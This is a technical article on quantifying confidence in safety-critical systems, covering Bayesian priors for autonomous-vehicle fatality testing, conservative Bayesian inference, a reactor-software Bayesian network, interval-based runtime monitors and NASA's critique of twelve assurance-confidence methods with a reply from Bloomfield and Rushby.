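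The first test of the method was to recover known failure rates in a made-up example with eight situations, defined by rain, wind and time of day. After 5,000 simulated uses, the estimates were close to the true rates, and the opinions about rare situations were still less certain than those about common ones.

CUBICS turns the detection counts for people, which were so much worse in fog, into these estimates:

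| Situation | Detected | Missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

For the foggy situation, 95% of the beta distribution lies between 0.10 and 0.44. Herd and colleagues list it among the situations where detection looks adequate but needs more testing, although the whole range is far below the pooled rate. An engineer could already exclude foggy dawns from the conditions of use, and collect more data to find out how bad the detector is there.

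The range assumes that the 22 detections are independent. If most of these people appeared together in three or four images, the evidence would be weaker than that of 22 independent detections. Herd and colleagues also point out that missing a nearby pedestrian in full view matters more than missing a distant one who is mostly hidden. Defining the situations more narrowly would separate such cases, but would leave less data for each situation.

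### Twenty-one times more uncertainty

CUBICS can also combine the separate opinions into one, weighting each situation by how often it occurs. For people, the combined estimate is 0.653, the same as the pooled one, but its uncertainty is 0.00174 rather than 0.000081, about 21 times as high. The ratio is 15 for bicycles, 21 for trucks and 25 for cars. Herd and colleagues interpret the difference as uncertainty that pooling hides, which comes partly from having little data on some situations and partly from not knowing exactly how common each situation is.

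The difference is smaller when measured by the detection rate, whose 95% range becomes less than five times as wide, going from 0.647–0.659 to 0.626–0.681.

Most of the increase probably comes from the deduction operator. In Jøsang's formula, the combined uncertainty is a weighted sum of the uncertainties for each situation, plus a term for uncertainty about how common each situation is. Suppose a detector finds 630 of 900 people in clear weather and 30 of 100 in fog. Pooling all 1,000 cases gives an uncertainty of 2 / 1,002, or 0.0020. Treated separately, the clear opinion has an uncertainty of 0.0022 and a weight of 0.9, and the foggy opinion has an uncertainty of 0.0196 and a weight of 0.1. Each contributes about 0.0020, so the weighted sum is about 0.0040, twice the pooled uncertainty, before the extra term is added.

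Each situation adds about as much to the sum as the whole pooled uncertainty, regardless of how well the detector performs in it. The CUBICS test has five weather categories and three times of day, which make 15 situations. If all 15 contain data, the sum would be about 15 times the pooled uncertainty, even for a detector that worked equally well in all of them.

In *Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, Kaplan, Şensoy and colleagues had already found that deduction gave the right average but overestimated the spread of the result in simulations with known probabilities. They propose a replacement that matches both. In the example with 1,000 people, their variance formula gives a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, practically the same as pooling, while the deduced opinion implies 2.3.

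The pooled estimate is therefore not overconfident about the average detection rate, as long as the car meets each situation as often as it occurs in the dataset. It becomes misleading when the mix of situations changes. If a tenth of the pedestrians in some town appeared in fog at dawn or dusk, the average would fall to about 0.61, which can be calculated only from the separate opinions.

### When the situation is itself uncertain

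When a car can't determine for certain whether it is in fog, CUBICS divides each result among the possible situations by probability. If the car estimates a probability of 0.8 for clear weather and 0.2 for fog, a missed pedestrian adds 0.8 to the failure count for clear weather and 0.2 to the failure count for fog.

This division ignores that the miss is itself evidence of fog. Suppose the detector misses 35% of people in clear weather and 75% in fog. By Bayes' rule, a miss raises the probability of fog from 0.2 to 0.35, so 0.35 of the failure should go in the foggy count. If the car always gave clear weather a probability of 80%, and the weather was clear 80% of the time, fractional updating would estimate a miss rate of 43% for both clear weather and fog. The separate opinions would then not show that the detector does worse in fog.

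The published tests do not measure this effect. In the made-up example, the software had access to the true situation each time, so every result went to a single count.

A separate test examined wrong labels. Herd and colleagues moved up to half of the evidence from clear days into one of two other situations, snowy nights or foggy dawns. Both estimates became too optimistic, and the foggy one changed more because it had so little evidence of its own. Applying the CUBICS formulas to the published counts shows how quickly this happens:

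| Share of clear-day evidence moved to foggy dawns | Estimated detection rate in fog | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.25 | 0.083 |
| 1% | 0.51 | 0.030 |
| 10% | 0.63 | 0.004 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.001 |

Herd and colleagues report that uncertainty increases as they misassign more evidence, and conclude that wrong labels do not produce falsely precise estimates. But under their formula, uncertainty must fall whenever a situation gains evidence, whether or not the evidence belongs there. They also report that the ranking of the situations by risk stayed the same in their tests, but with these counts, moving 3% of the clear-day evidence is enough to make a foggy dawn look slightly safer than a rainy night.

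Wrong labels are therefore most dangerous for the rare situations that CUBICS is designed to expose. The foggy images contain only 22 people, so engineers could easily have someone check each image's weather label before relying on the foggy estimate.

The choice of base rate has a much smaller effect. Herd and colleagues varied it from 0.1, a pessimistic starting assumption, to 0.9, an optimistic one:

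| Base rate | Clear, daytime | Fog, dawn or dusk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6499 | 0.217 |
| 0.5 | 0.6501 | 0.250 |
| 0.9 | 0.6503 | 0.283 |

The shift is the change in base rate multiplied by the uncertainty. For fog, this is 0.8 × 0.083, or 0.067. With less evidence, the base rate matters far more. The test images contained a single truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. With a base rate of 0.5, the estimated detection rate for such trucks is 0.33, all of which comes from the base rate. Base rates of 0.1 and 0.9 would give estimates of 0.07 and 0.60.

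All these figures use a prior weight of 2, so the base rate counts only as much as two observations. With a weight of 20, the same two base rates would put the detection rate for people in fog at 0.17 and 0.55.

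## How much the prior decides when failures are rare

In the CUBICS tests, the base rate mattered most for situations with almost no data. Fatal crashes raise the same problem on a larger scale, because an automated vehicle can easily drive tens of millions of miles without one, even if it is no safer than a human driver. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that an automated vehicle would have to drive about 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it matches this rate.

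The calculation treats each mile as an independent trial with the same probability p of a fatality, so the chance of n clean miles is (1 − p)^n. For a vehicle exactly as dangerous as human drivers, that chance falls to 5% when

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

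The 95% describes how hard the test is to pass, not the probability that a vehicle that passes is safe. Suppose that 99 designs in 100 are slightly worse than human drivers and the other one never causes a death. About 5% of the worse designs would by luck complete 275 million miles without a death, and they would make up 83% of the designs that passed. The probability that a particular vehicle is safe therefore depends on a prior.

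### Two neutral priors

An assessor who wants to avoid favouring any answer might choose the uniform prior from the distance sensor example, which spreads belief evenly over all failure rates. Another common choice is the Jeffreys prior, designed so that the conclusions do not depend on the scale used to express the rate. It gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior does. With k failures in n trials, the expected failure rate is (k + 1) / (n + 2) under the uniform prior and (k + 0.5) / (n + 1) under the Jeffreys prior.

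| Failures in 1,000 trials | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,002 | 1 in 2,002 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 in 501 | 1 in 667 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1 in 91 | 1 in 95 | 1.05 |

A longer record without failures does not reduce the ratio between the two answers, which still differ by a factor of two after a million trials. The priors lose their influence only as failures accumulate, and when those failures are fatal crashes, waiting for ten of them is unacceptable.

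The vehicle needs practically the same 275 million miles under the uniform prior as in the classical calculation, but only 176 million under the Jeffreys prior. Neither prior reflects what an engineer would believe about a car. The uniform prior assigns a 99% probability to more than one death every 100 miles. The car's chance of matching human drivers is 1 in 92 million under the uniform prior and about 1 in 15,000 under the Jeffreys prior.

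### The worst prior that fits

Strigini, Povyakalo, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference for assessors who can justify a few beliefs but not a complete prior. The assessor states those beliefs, and the method finds the prior consistent with them that gives the least favourable conclusion.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to the vehicle. Their assessor believes there is a 90% probability that the car meets its engineering goal, a fatality rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. The assessor also believes the rate cannot be below one death in 10^15 miles, because a tyre can fail on a motorway however good the software is.

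If the car has driven n miles without a fatality, the worst prior puts the whole 90% exactly at the goal, since a car any safer would be more likely to produce a clean record. It puts the other 10% just above the human rate, where the claim is false but a clean record is as likely as possible. With θ for the prior confidence in the goal, ε for the goal and p for the human rate, Bayes' rule gives

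confidence = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives 69 million miles. With only 10% prior confidence in the goal, the requirement is 476 million. The same formula gives the other rows:

| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Clean miles needed for 95% confidence of matching human drivers |
|---|---|
| 1% | 699 million |
| 10% | 476 million |
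| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 94% | 18 million |
| 95% | none |

The saving at 90% comes almost entirely from the prior. A car exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 47% chance of completing 69 million miles without a fatality, so this record is only about twice as likely for a car that meets the goal. That is enough to raise an assessor's confidence from 90% to 95%, but not enough to convince anyone who started out doubtful.

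The method is stricter than the classical calculation for claims close to the goal. It requires 69 billion miles to show that the fatality rate is no more than 10% above the goal, compared with 25 billion classically. No number of fatality-free miles can support a claim that the car is better than the goal, because the stated beliefs allow the whole 90% prior probability to lie exactly at the goal.

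### After a fatal crash

A single death changes the worst prior. The 90% moves from the goal to the lowest rate allowed, one death in 10^15 miles, because a death is least likely there and so counts most strongly against the car being good. By Zhao and colleagues' formula for this case, the car would then need about 1.56 billion miles to regain 95% confidence of matching human drivers, 22 times the original requirement. With a uniform prior, it would need 435 million.

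The lower limit, which made no difference when the record was clean, now has a large effect. Each time the assessor divides it by ten, the requirement rises by 211 million miles. With a limit of zero, no amount of further driving would be enough. If the assessor allows for the possibility that the car is extraordinarily safe, the car must therefore drive further after a crash to meet the requirement.

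With more deaths, the results move even further from those of ordinary priors. Zhao and colleagues calculate that a claim of being 20% better than human drivers, with a record that includes 43 deaths, requires 79 billion miles, against 6.4 billion with a uniform prior. Hardly anyone would put a 90% probability on a rate of one death in 10^15 miles, but Salako and Muhammad (2026) argue in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that the worst prior matters even if nobody holds it, because an assessor could hold it without contradicting the stated beliefs. The result is a guaranteed minimum confidence, which can be far below what a better-informed prior would give.

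### Support for the stated beliefs

Conservative Bayesian inference doesn't require a full prior distribution, but the 90% still needs evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest getting it from simulations and from verifying safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, which can be much simpler than the driving software. They also suggest using the fraction of similar systems, verified in the same way, that turned out to have no safety faults. That record is hard to obtain for such a demanding goal, because showing by driving alone that even one earlier design had met it would take about 27.5 billion failure-free miles.

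Salako and Muhammad accept that the evidence may not determine a single correct value. They recommend formally interviewing experts and, where several values are defensible, calculating the result for each. In the vehicle example, a regulator who could not decide between 50% and 90% would have to require 273 million miles as a precaution, almost as many as the classical calculation requires without a prior.

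Prior beliefs also affect how much evidence from one setting counts in another. Suppose the car has completed its 69 million miles in one city and the company wants to operate it in a second. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, the car needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs 19 million failure-free miles there, and at 80% confidence it needs about 170 million. This last figure is higher than the 69 million needed if the assessor ignores the evidence from the first city, because the 69 million assumes 90% prior confidence that the car meets the goal in the second city. The same calculation applies to a new software version.

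### When a cautious calculation is optimistic

A prior that is the worst case for one question may not be the worst case for another, and Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing it produces errors on the optimistic side. For example, an assessor starts with 90% confidence in the goal and then observes one million clean miles. The prior that minimises confidence that the vehicle matches human drivers puts the remaining 10% at the human rate, which makes the expected fatality rate about a ninth of the human one. With the same beliefs and record, the prior that maximises the expected rate puts the 10% near one death per million miles, which makes the expected rate 3.6 times the human one.

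Missing detail in the data can have a similar effect. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, but many logs record only that a failure occurred. The missing detail makes no difference until the first failure, but can then greatly change how much evidence is needed. In their example, a monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who takes the type of failure into account then needs roughly 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, while one who doesn't needs about a thousandth as many.

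The gap arises because a good monitor might almost never make the kind of mistake that occurred, so the mistake is strong evidence that the monitor is bad. If the assessor sets a lower limit only on the total failure rate, a good monitor might never make that kind of mistake at all, and one such mistake then permanently reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero. When the log doesn't record the types of mistake, Salako and Muhammad advise calculating the result for every possible combination of types and using the lowest.

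They also relax the assumption that failures are independent. If the assessor has some doubt about independence, the guaranteed confidence first rises as the clean record grows, then eventually falls towards zero. In a simplified version of the vehicle example, suppose the assessor gives an 89% probability that the car is exactly at the goal, 10% that it is at the human rate, and 1% that it is a dangerous car whose crashes come in clusters, so that it would have a clean record in any test drive. Confidence that the car is at the goal is 98% after 275 million clean miles, but it drops to 97% after 10 billion and 28% after 50 billion. Even a car at the goal should have had several fatal crashes by then, so the clean record makes the dangerous car more likely.

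### A network for reactor software

In a Bayesian network that relies on experts, every table they fill in contains their prior beliefs. Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2018), in *Developing a Bayesian Belief Network Model*, built such a network for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to estimate how often software fails to shut down a reactor when a measurement crosses a safety limit. Real demands on this software are rare and failures are rarer still, so the network bases its estimate on how the software was developed. It covers five phases of development, from writing the requirements to installation. In each phase, the quality of the development work affects how many defects enter the software, and the quality of the checking affects how many the developers find. BAHAMAS, a method from Idaho National Laboratory, similarly traces software failures to human errors during development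 instead of relying on test data.

The researchers consulted experts in three rounds. Thirteen reviewed the structure of the network. Seven, from different organisations in the nuclear industry, then received a questionnaire about the numbers, but only two completed all of it. In the last round, one expert for each of two trial systems rated the quality of the work on that system as high, medium or low.

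The experts disagreed most about how many defects developers introduce. Their median estimates for medium-quality work on the requirements were 0.012, 0.1, 0.7, 1.0 and 4.0 defects per function point, a unit of software size. For a program of 50 function points, these estimates range from 0.6 to 200 defects. Three experts put the chance that good checking finds a defect left over from an earlier phase at 75% to 85%, and two put it at 30% and 12%, for an average of 56%.

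Chu and colleagues pooled the experts' answers into one distribution for each quantity, then updated some of these distributions with published data on other software and with defect reports from the two trial systems. For the requirements phase, the pooled distribution had a mean of about 1.2 defects per function point, and the updates reduced it to 0.39. The published parameters imply that the experts' pooled answers counted as only 0.38 of an observation, while the published data counted as one and the defect reports as two. The experts disagreed so widely that even a small amount of data outweighed their combined opinion. The researchers had to choose how much weight to give the published data because they did not know how many projects it came from.

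### What the reactor network calculated

The network's main output is a number of remaining defects, which the researchers converted into a probability of failure. From operating records, they estimated that existing protection software fails on average 5.5 times in 10,000 demands. They divided this rate by about 5.3, the number of defects the network predicts for a typical program, to get a failure probability per defect of about 1 in 10,000.

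| Trial system | Expected remaining defects | Mean probability of failure per demand | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| control system at an Idaho test reactor | 6.0 | 0.00060 | 0.000009 | 0.0014 |
| prototype Korean protection system | 9.9 | 0.00095 | 0.000019 | 0.0024 |

This conversion makes the result less dependent on the experts than it may appear. If they had all doubled their defect estimates, and the outside data had not offset this, the count would have doubled for both the typical program and the trial systems, and the failure probabilities would have stayed about the same. In effect, the network scales the operating record up or down according to how a system compares with a typical one.

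In the operating record, protection systems at five Korean plants had handled 25 reactor trips, including tests, without a failure. From this record alone, the researchers estimated a failure probability of about 4% using a uniform prior. A Jeffreys prior would have given 2%. Their combined analysis of several such records left out the one failure in the US data because nobody knew how often that type of equipment had been needed.

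The failure estimates in the table also depend heavily on whether a reader uses the mean or the median. For the Idaho system, the mean corresponds to one failure in about 1,700 demands and the median to one in 110,000. The mean failure probability is so much higher because it gives weight to the small chance that the program is very unreliable. The NRC report presents these results as a test of whether the method is feasible and says it is inappropriate to use them in regulatory decisions.

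### Which inputs matter

Sensitivity analysis shows how far a result depends on an input by changing the input and recalculating. When Chu and colleagues removed the two most divergent opinions about defect numbers, the expected number of new defects changed by less than 5% in each of the first three phases, but fell by 21% in the testing phase and 59% in the installation phase. The change was small in the requirements phase, where the estimates differed more than 300-fold, partly because of the weight given to the outside data. A weakness of removing divergent experts is that they may be right.

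Program size had a larger effect than most of these disagreements. The researchers estimated from its lines of code that the Korean program had between 42 and 120 function points, and the expected number of remaining defects ranged from 7.4 to 30.3 accordingly. In a typical program, raising the quality of the final checks from medium to high removed 65% of the remaining defects. The same improvement in the requirements phase made practically no difference, because later checks would catch most defects from that phase anyway. Counting the function points properly and examining the final checks would therefore improve the estimate more than asking more questions about the requirements.

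Changing one input at a time can miss combinations that matter. An interval-valued network instead carries a range for each uncertain probability through the calculation. Khakzad (2019), in *System safety assessment under epistemic uncertainty*, describes two experts who estimate the probability that a system is down, one at 0.1 to 0.3 and the other at 0.4 to 0.7. Dempster's rule combines these into 0.22 to 0.30, which is inside the first expert's range and outside the second's, although both experts had equal standing.

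Khakzad avoids this by using the lowest and highest estimates as limits. For the two experts, the probability of "down" would be between 0.1 and 0.7, which means a mass of 0.1 on "down", 0.3 on "up" and 0.6 on "up or down". The network includes "up or down" as a third state of the variable, so ordinary Bayesian network software can do the calculation. Suppose the system has an independent backup whose probability of being down is between 0.05 and 0.2. The probability that both are down is then between 0.005 (0.1 × 0.05) and 0.14 (0.7 × 0.2).

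The upper limit is 28 times the lower one. That interval may be too wide for a decision, but it accurately reflects how little the experts agree. When a variable has four or more states, many mass functions fit the same limits, so Khakzad uses a rule of thumb to select one when converting the limits into masses. The limits come from the experts, so if all the experts are too optimistic, the interval will be too.

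### Monitors that assume the worst

A runtime monitor can use intervals in the same way, by reporting the highest risk its model allows. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an aircraft approaching a runway while vehicles move on the ground. The aircraft's cameras are imperfect, so the monitor has to infer where the vehicles are and how likely they are to get too close.

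Their method uses a hidden Markov model, in which a system moves between states that the monitor cannot observe directly, and each state makes certain observations more or less likely. In the interval version, the probability of each move is a range. The software adjusts the initial ranges using simulated runs. It also finds where the monitor's risk estimates are still too uncertain and refines the model there. During operation, the monitor reports the highest risk that any model within these ranges gives for the observations so far.

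Suppose a vehicle waiting beside the runway has between a 2% and a 10% chance of driving onto it in the next few seconds. A camera reports movement in 90% of cases where the vehicle drives on and in 30% of cases where it stays put. If the camera reports movement, Bayes' rule puts the probability that the vehicle is on the runway at 5.8% for a 2% prior and 25% for a 10% prior. To be cautious, the monitor reports the higher value. If more simulated runs narrowed the prior to between 3% and 5%, it would report 14%, so this caution raises the estimate less as evidence accumulates.

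Skurka and colleagues call a monitor cautious if its risk estimate is never below that of an ideal monitor, which has the same observations and uses the true probabilities. They prove that their monitor is cautious whenever the true model lies within the learned ranges. In their experiments, it was safer and more accurate than monitors trained on the same amount of data without a model of the system.

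The guarantee depends on that condition. If vehicles at a real airport drove onto the runway 20% of the time, the correct risk after the camera's report would be 43%, but a monitor with a range of 3% to 5% would still report 14%. More simulated runs would narrow the range around the simulator's probability without correcting this error. Observations of real vehicles could show that the range is wrong.

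## NASA's test of twelve methods for quantifying confidence

Researchers can check a runtime monitor by comparing its estimates with what happens next. Confidence in a whole safety argument is harder to check, because its top claim is often that accidents will be extremely rare. Researchers who propose a way to calculate this confidence usually illustrate it with a single example whose result looks sensible. Graydon and Holloway looked for examples where the proposed methods give implausible results.

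In a NASA study, Graydon and Holloway examined twelve methods from fifteen papers to find out whether any of them gives a number good enough for deciding whether a critical system should enter service. Five of the methods use Bayesian networks, six use Dempster-Shafer theory or one of its relatives, and one uses a weighted average.

For each method, the NASA researchers first tried to reproduce the published example to check that they understood the calculation. They then made a change to the example that should matter a great deal, such as adding evidence of a dangerous fault, or one that should not matter at all. They kept the original formulas and weights where they could, so that nobody could blame the results on an unfair choice of settings.

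Graydon and Holloway found implausible results for nine of the twelve methods. They could not test the other three, because two of the papers had no worked example they could reproduce, and they did not understand the third paper's variables well enough to construct a fair variant.

A counterexample does not prove that a method is usually wrong. A supporter could still argue that the method beats unaided judgement on average, but would need experiments or historical records to show this.

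### Twenty-one hazards

One of the six methods in the Dempster-Shafer family comes from Anaheed Ayoub and colleagues. For each piece of evidence, an assessor assigns masses to "sufficient", "insufficient" and "uncertain". If two pieces of evidence independently support the same claim, the method combines them using Dempster's rule. If several subclaims each cover part of a claim, it takes a weighted average of their masses.

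Graydon and Holloway expanded the published example to 21 hazards. Engineers have used mathematical proofs to show that they eliminated the first twenty, and each proof gets 0.8 for sufficient, 0.1 for insufficient and 0.1 for uncertain. The last hazard has a fault tree analysis (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and test results (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). Dempster's rule discards a conflict of 0.19 and gives 0.815, 0.111 and 0.074. With equal weights, the support for the claim that the engineers have dealt with all the hazards is

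(20 × 0.8 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.801

Now suppose that somebody entered the wrong premises into the proof software for one hazard, so the proof does not show what it was meant to show. Graydon and Holloway change its masses to 0.05 for sufficient, 0.90 for insufficient and 0.05 for uncertain. The support for the top claim becomes

(19 × 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.765

Ayoub and colleagues give no exact rule for accepting an argument, but they reject one argument because its uncertainty is very high compared with its support. The argument here has an uncertainty of only 0.096, so it passes. It also passes, with a support of 0.777, if all the proofs are sound but operating records show that the last hazard occurs far more often than the safety case allows.

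The average measures how well the engineers have dealt with the hazards overall, but the claim is that they have dealt with all of them, so a single uncontrolled hazard makes it false. Graydon and Holloway found that good evidence could hide missing or contrary evidence in six of the twelve methods. One of the six, by Zeng, Lu and Zhong, uses a modified Dempster's rule. In an example with four safety requirements, lowering confidence in one requirement from very high to very low reduces the mass on "very high" confidence in the whole system only from 0.988 to 0.973.

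A method from Duan and colleagues, based on subjective logic, gave a more debatable result. In their example, an airport X-ray machine has software that controls the dose and a separate timer that can cut it off. Graydon and Holloway supposed that a proof strongly supported the software and a failed test strongly contradicted it. The method gives the software a belief of 0.49 and a disbelief of 0.49, yet the belief that the machine is safe from overexposure is 0.90. The method combines the two subclaims with "or", which would be reasonable if the timer could prevent overexposure by itself. If safety needs both, the belief should be about 0.40. In either case the failed test needs to be investigated, but a belief of 0.90 gives no reason to investigate it.

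### When the number of hazards changes

Engineers have some freedom in how they divide dangerous situations into hazards. Graydon and Holloway merged nineteen of the well-supported hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence. They report that support for the top claim then drops from 0.765 to 0.079, with an uncertainty of 0.868, so regrouping the hazards is enough to make an acceptable argument unacceptable.

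That figure is an arithmetic mistake. Only three hazards remain after the merger, but 0.079 is the result of dividing by 21. The method actually gives

(0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 3 = 0.555

with 0.370 for insufficient and 0.075 for uncertain. The uncertainty is still low compared with the support, so by the same informal test the argument would pass. The reversal disappears, but a drop from 0.765 to 0.555 is still large for a change that has no effect on safety.

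The same problem appears in Yamamoto's method, the only one based purely on a weighted average, even though the arithmetic is correct. The method scores each claim from −2 for "strongly unsatisfied" to 2 for "strongly satisfied". In the NASA example, nine of ten hazards score 2, and the tenth scores −1 because the responsible engineer thinks it is probably not under control. The whole system scores 1.85, which rounds to "strongly satisfied". Merging the nine hazards that score 2 into one reduces the system's score to 1.25, or "satisfied".

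Better weights would solve this part of the problem. If the merged hazard in Ayoub's method had nineteen times the weight of each of the others, the support would stay at 0.765. The papers use equal weights in their examples and do not explain how to choose others. But even with perfect weights, the average would still hide the failed proof.

### Multiplying instead of averaging

Multiplying the support for each hazard would expose one with low support, because a single low number lowers the whole product. But the product for the original 21 hazards is already less than 0.01 (0.8²⁰ × 0.815) before anything goes wrong.

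Cyra and Górski use a formula of this type when a claim needs all its subclaims. Their assessors choose one of four decisions about each claim, from "rejectable" to "acceptable", and one of six levels of confidence in that decision. Graydon and Holloway applied the method to a system with twenty hazards:

| Assessor's confidence that each hazard is under control | Resulting confidence that the system is safe |
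|---|---|
| certain for nineteen, very high for one | very high |
| certain for four, very high for thirteen, high for three | very low |
| certain for four, very high for one, high for fifteen | none |
| certain for nineteen, with strong evidence against the other | none |

The last two systems get the same result, so no threshold could accept one and reject the other. Yet the assessor has at least high confidence about every hazard in one of them and good reason to think the other is dangerous.

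Cyra and Górski tested their method on people, which hardly anyone else in the study had done. They divided 31 master's students into three groups, one for each type of argument, and gave each student five simple arguments. The students judged how strongly the premises supported each conclusion and then how far they accepted the conclusion. Cyra and Górski used the answers to set the functions that convert the verbal scale into numbers, then compared the method's assessments with the students'.

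The method's results typically differed from the students' answers by 0.66 to 1.10 steps on the scale (root mean square), depending on the type of argument and whether the students were judging the decision or the confidence. The students' own answers varied about as much, by 0.62 to 1.03 steps, when they assessed an argument a second time.

A perfect method, one that always gave a student's typical answer, would have done better than that, being off by only 0.44 to 0.73 steps. This assumes that a student's answers vary randomly around the typical one, so that two answers differ from each other by about 1.4 times as much as each differs from the typical answer.

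Graydon and Holloway call the results encouraging but note that Cyra and Górski seem to have used the same answers to set up the method and to test it. Experienced safety assessors might also judge arguments differently from students. The experiment measured how closely the method's results matched the students' judgments, and the students could all have been wrong about the same argument.

### A hazard list that nobody trusts

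Safety arguments also depend on whether the engineers have found all the hazards. In 2012 Xingyu Zhao, Dajian Zhang and colleagues published a Bayesian network for the argument that a system is safe because its engineers have eliminated hazards A and B. With 90% confidence that both hazards have been eliminated and 85% confidence that the list of hazards is complete, the network gives 89.5% confidence that the system is safe. When Graydon and Holloway reduced the confidence that the list is complete to 0.1%, the confidence in safety fell only to 86.4%.

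The cause is a single probability table. If the hazard list is incomplete but engineers could obtain the missing information, the table gives an 80% probability that the premises are adequate. If they could not obtain it, the probability rises to 100%, which treats a gap that nobody can fill as harmless. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues themselves call the table "very arbitrary". The printed inputs also do not match the published results. The printed probability that the missing information is obtainable is 85%, which would make the final figure 74.7%, but the published results require 20%. Even 74.7% would be far too high for someone who has almost no trust in the hazard list.

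A Bayesian network can also lose information because of the variables its designers choose. The SERENE project's manual presents a network that estimates safety from how often a system fails and how severe its failures are. Graydon and Holloway describe two systems with four types of failure each. In the first, the worst failure is among the rarest and the most frequent one is nearly harmless. In the second, the most frequent failure is also the worst. The expected harm differs by a factor of about a million, but the network gives the same result for both because it records frequency and severity separately. An arrow between the two variables would preserve the connection.

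### Objections first, numbers second

Bloomfield and Rushby replied to the NASA study in December 2025. In their framework, Assurance 2.0, an argument must pass two checks before anyone calculates confidence in it. Reviewers look for defeaters, and the engineers must answer each one or show that the risk it leaves is negligible. The reviewers also check that the evidence supports the claims, that every subclaim is true, and that each conclusion follows from its subclaims. Confidence is then used to compare arguments, find where more evidence would help most, and decide how much effort a less critical component deserves.

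Their formula for each step depends on how the subclaims relate to the claim above them. For three subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, the main options give very different results:

| Relation between the subclaims | Formula | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| all needed, relation unknown | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | 0.55 |
| all needed, independent | product of the confidences | 0.61 |
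| separate parts of equal importance | average | 0.85 |
| one covers all that the others cover | highest confidence | 0.90 |
| independent checks of the whole claim | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 0.997 |

A doubt is 1 minus a confidence, so the doubts here are 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2. When each subclaim depends on the success of the previous one, Bloomfield and Rushby now multiply the confidences, which is one of their two older formulas. In an example from Barrett and colleagues, a dangerous AI function must be out of service within a week of a new kind of cyberattack. Confidence is 48% that monitoring will detect the attack in time, 81% that the safety case will then be updated in time, and 56% that the function will then go offline in time. The product is 22%. The doubts add up to more than 1, so the formula that uses their sum gives zero.

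The last formula in the table applies when different methods examine the same claim. If tests give 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and an independent analysis gives 90%, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply the resulting 99.5% confidence by their confidence in a "sideclaim", the condition that makes the step valid, which here is that the two methods are adequate and independent. With 90% confidence in the sideclaim, the result is just under 90%, which is lower than the confidence from the tests alone. This result is too low if the only doubt about the sideclaim is whether the methods are independent, because the tests would still support the claim even if the analysis added nothing.

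Averaging is the formula closest to the methods NASA criticised. Bloomfield and Rushby weight each part by its share of the total concern. If 60% of the risk comes from one hazard, 30% from another and 10% from other situations, and the confidences are 90%, 95% and 80% respectively, the weighted average is 90.5%. This is correct if exactly one of the situations will occur and the claim is that the system will cope with it, but not if the claim is that the engineers have eliminated every hazard. With two equally weighted hazards at 95% and 50%, the average is 72.5%, but the probability that both have been eliminated cannot exceed 50%.

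### How the reply deals with the counterexamples

Bloomfield and Rushby respond to the example of one failed proof among 21 hazards by saying that no reviewer would judge that subclaim true, so the assessment would stop before anyone calculated an average. Operating records that contradict a claim would count as a defeater and would also stop the assessment. They concede that most methods, including their own, respond little to one weak subclaim among many. Only the earlier judgement protects against overlooking such a subclaim.

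A rule that stops the assessment protects against the cases that NASA constructed, because in each of them somebody already knows about the bad evidence. Graydon and Holloway feared that engineers would use a high score as an excuse not to investigate. The rule removes that excuse, and engineers could add it to Ayoub's method too.

The reply is weaker when a subclaim is doubtful without being clearly false. Suppose that twenty subclaims deserve 95% confidence and one deserves 60%. Hafver and colleagues explain that "true" in Assurance 2.0 means reasonable or plausible, not certain, so one reviewer might accept the weak subclaim and another might reject it. If it passes, the average is 93.3%, only slightly below the 95% it would be if all the subclaims were equally strong. Bloomfield and Rushby expect subclaims that are only weakly true to show up in the numbers, but a reader would have to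 look at all 21 to notice the 60%, which isn't visible in the top figure. Setting a minimum confidence for every essential subclaim would prevent this, although somebody would have to justify the minimum.

Bloomfield and Rushby's answer about the number of hazards is less convincing. They consider the example contrived because arguments divide naturally into parts. They add that if engineers split a test campaign into ten smaller ones, each would deserve less confidence than the whole, so the average would not change much. That may be true of test campaigns, but it is not true of claims about hazards. Anyone who is 95% confident that engineers have eliminated all of ten hazards must be at least 95% confident about each one. Splitting the 95% claim in the two-hazard example into ten equally weighted claims therefore raises the average from 72.5% to at least 90.9%. A better answer, already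 available in their own formula, is to divide the original weight among the ten parts. The average then stays at 72.5% if each part keeps a confidence of 95%.

They agree with NASA's criticism of the multiplication in Cyra and Górski's method, which resembles their own former rule. They still find such formulas useful as a warning, because a sharp drop in confidence can show where an argument has many subclaims or a weak one.

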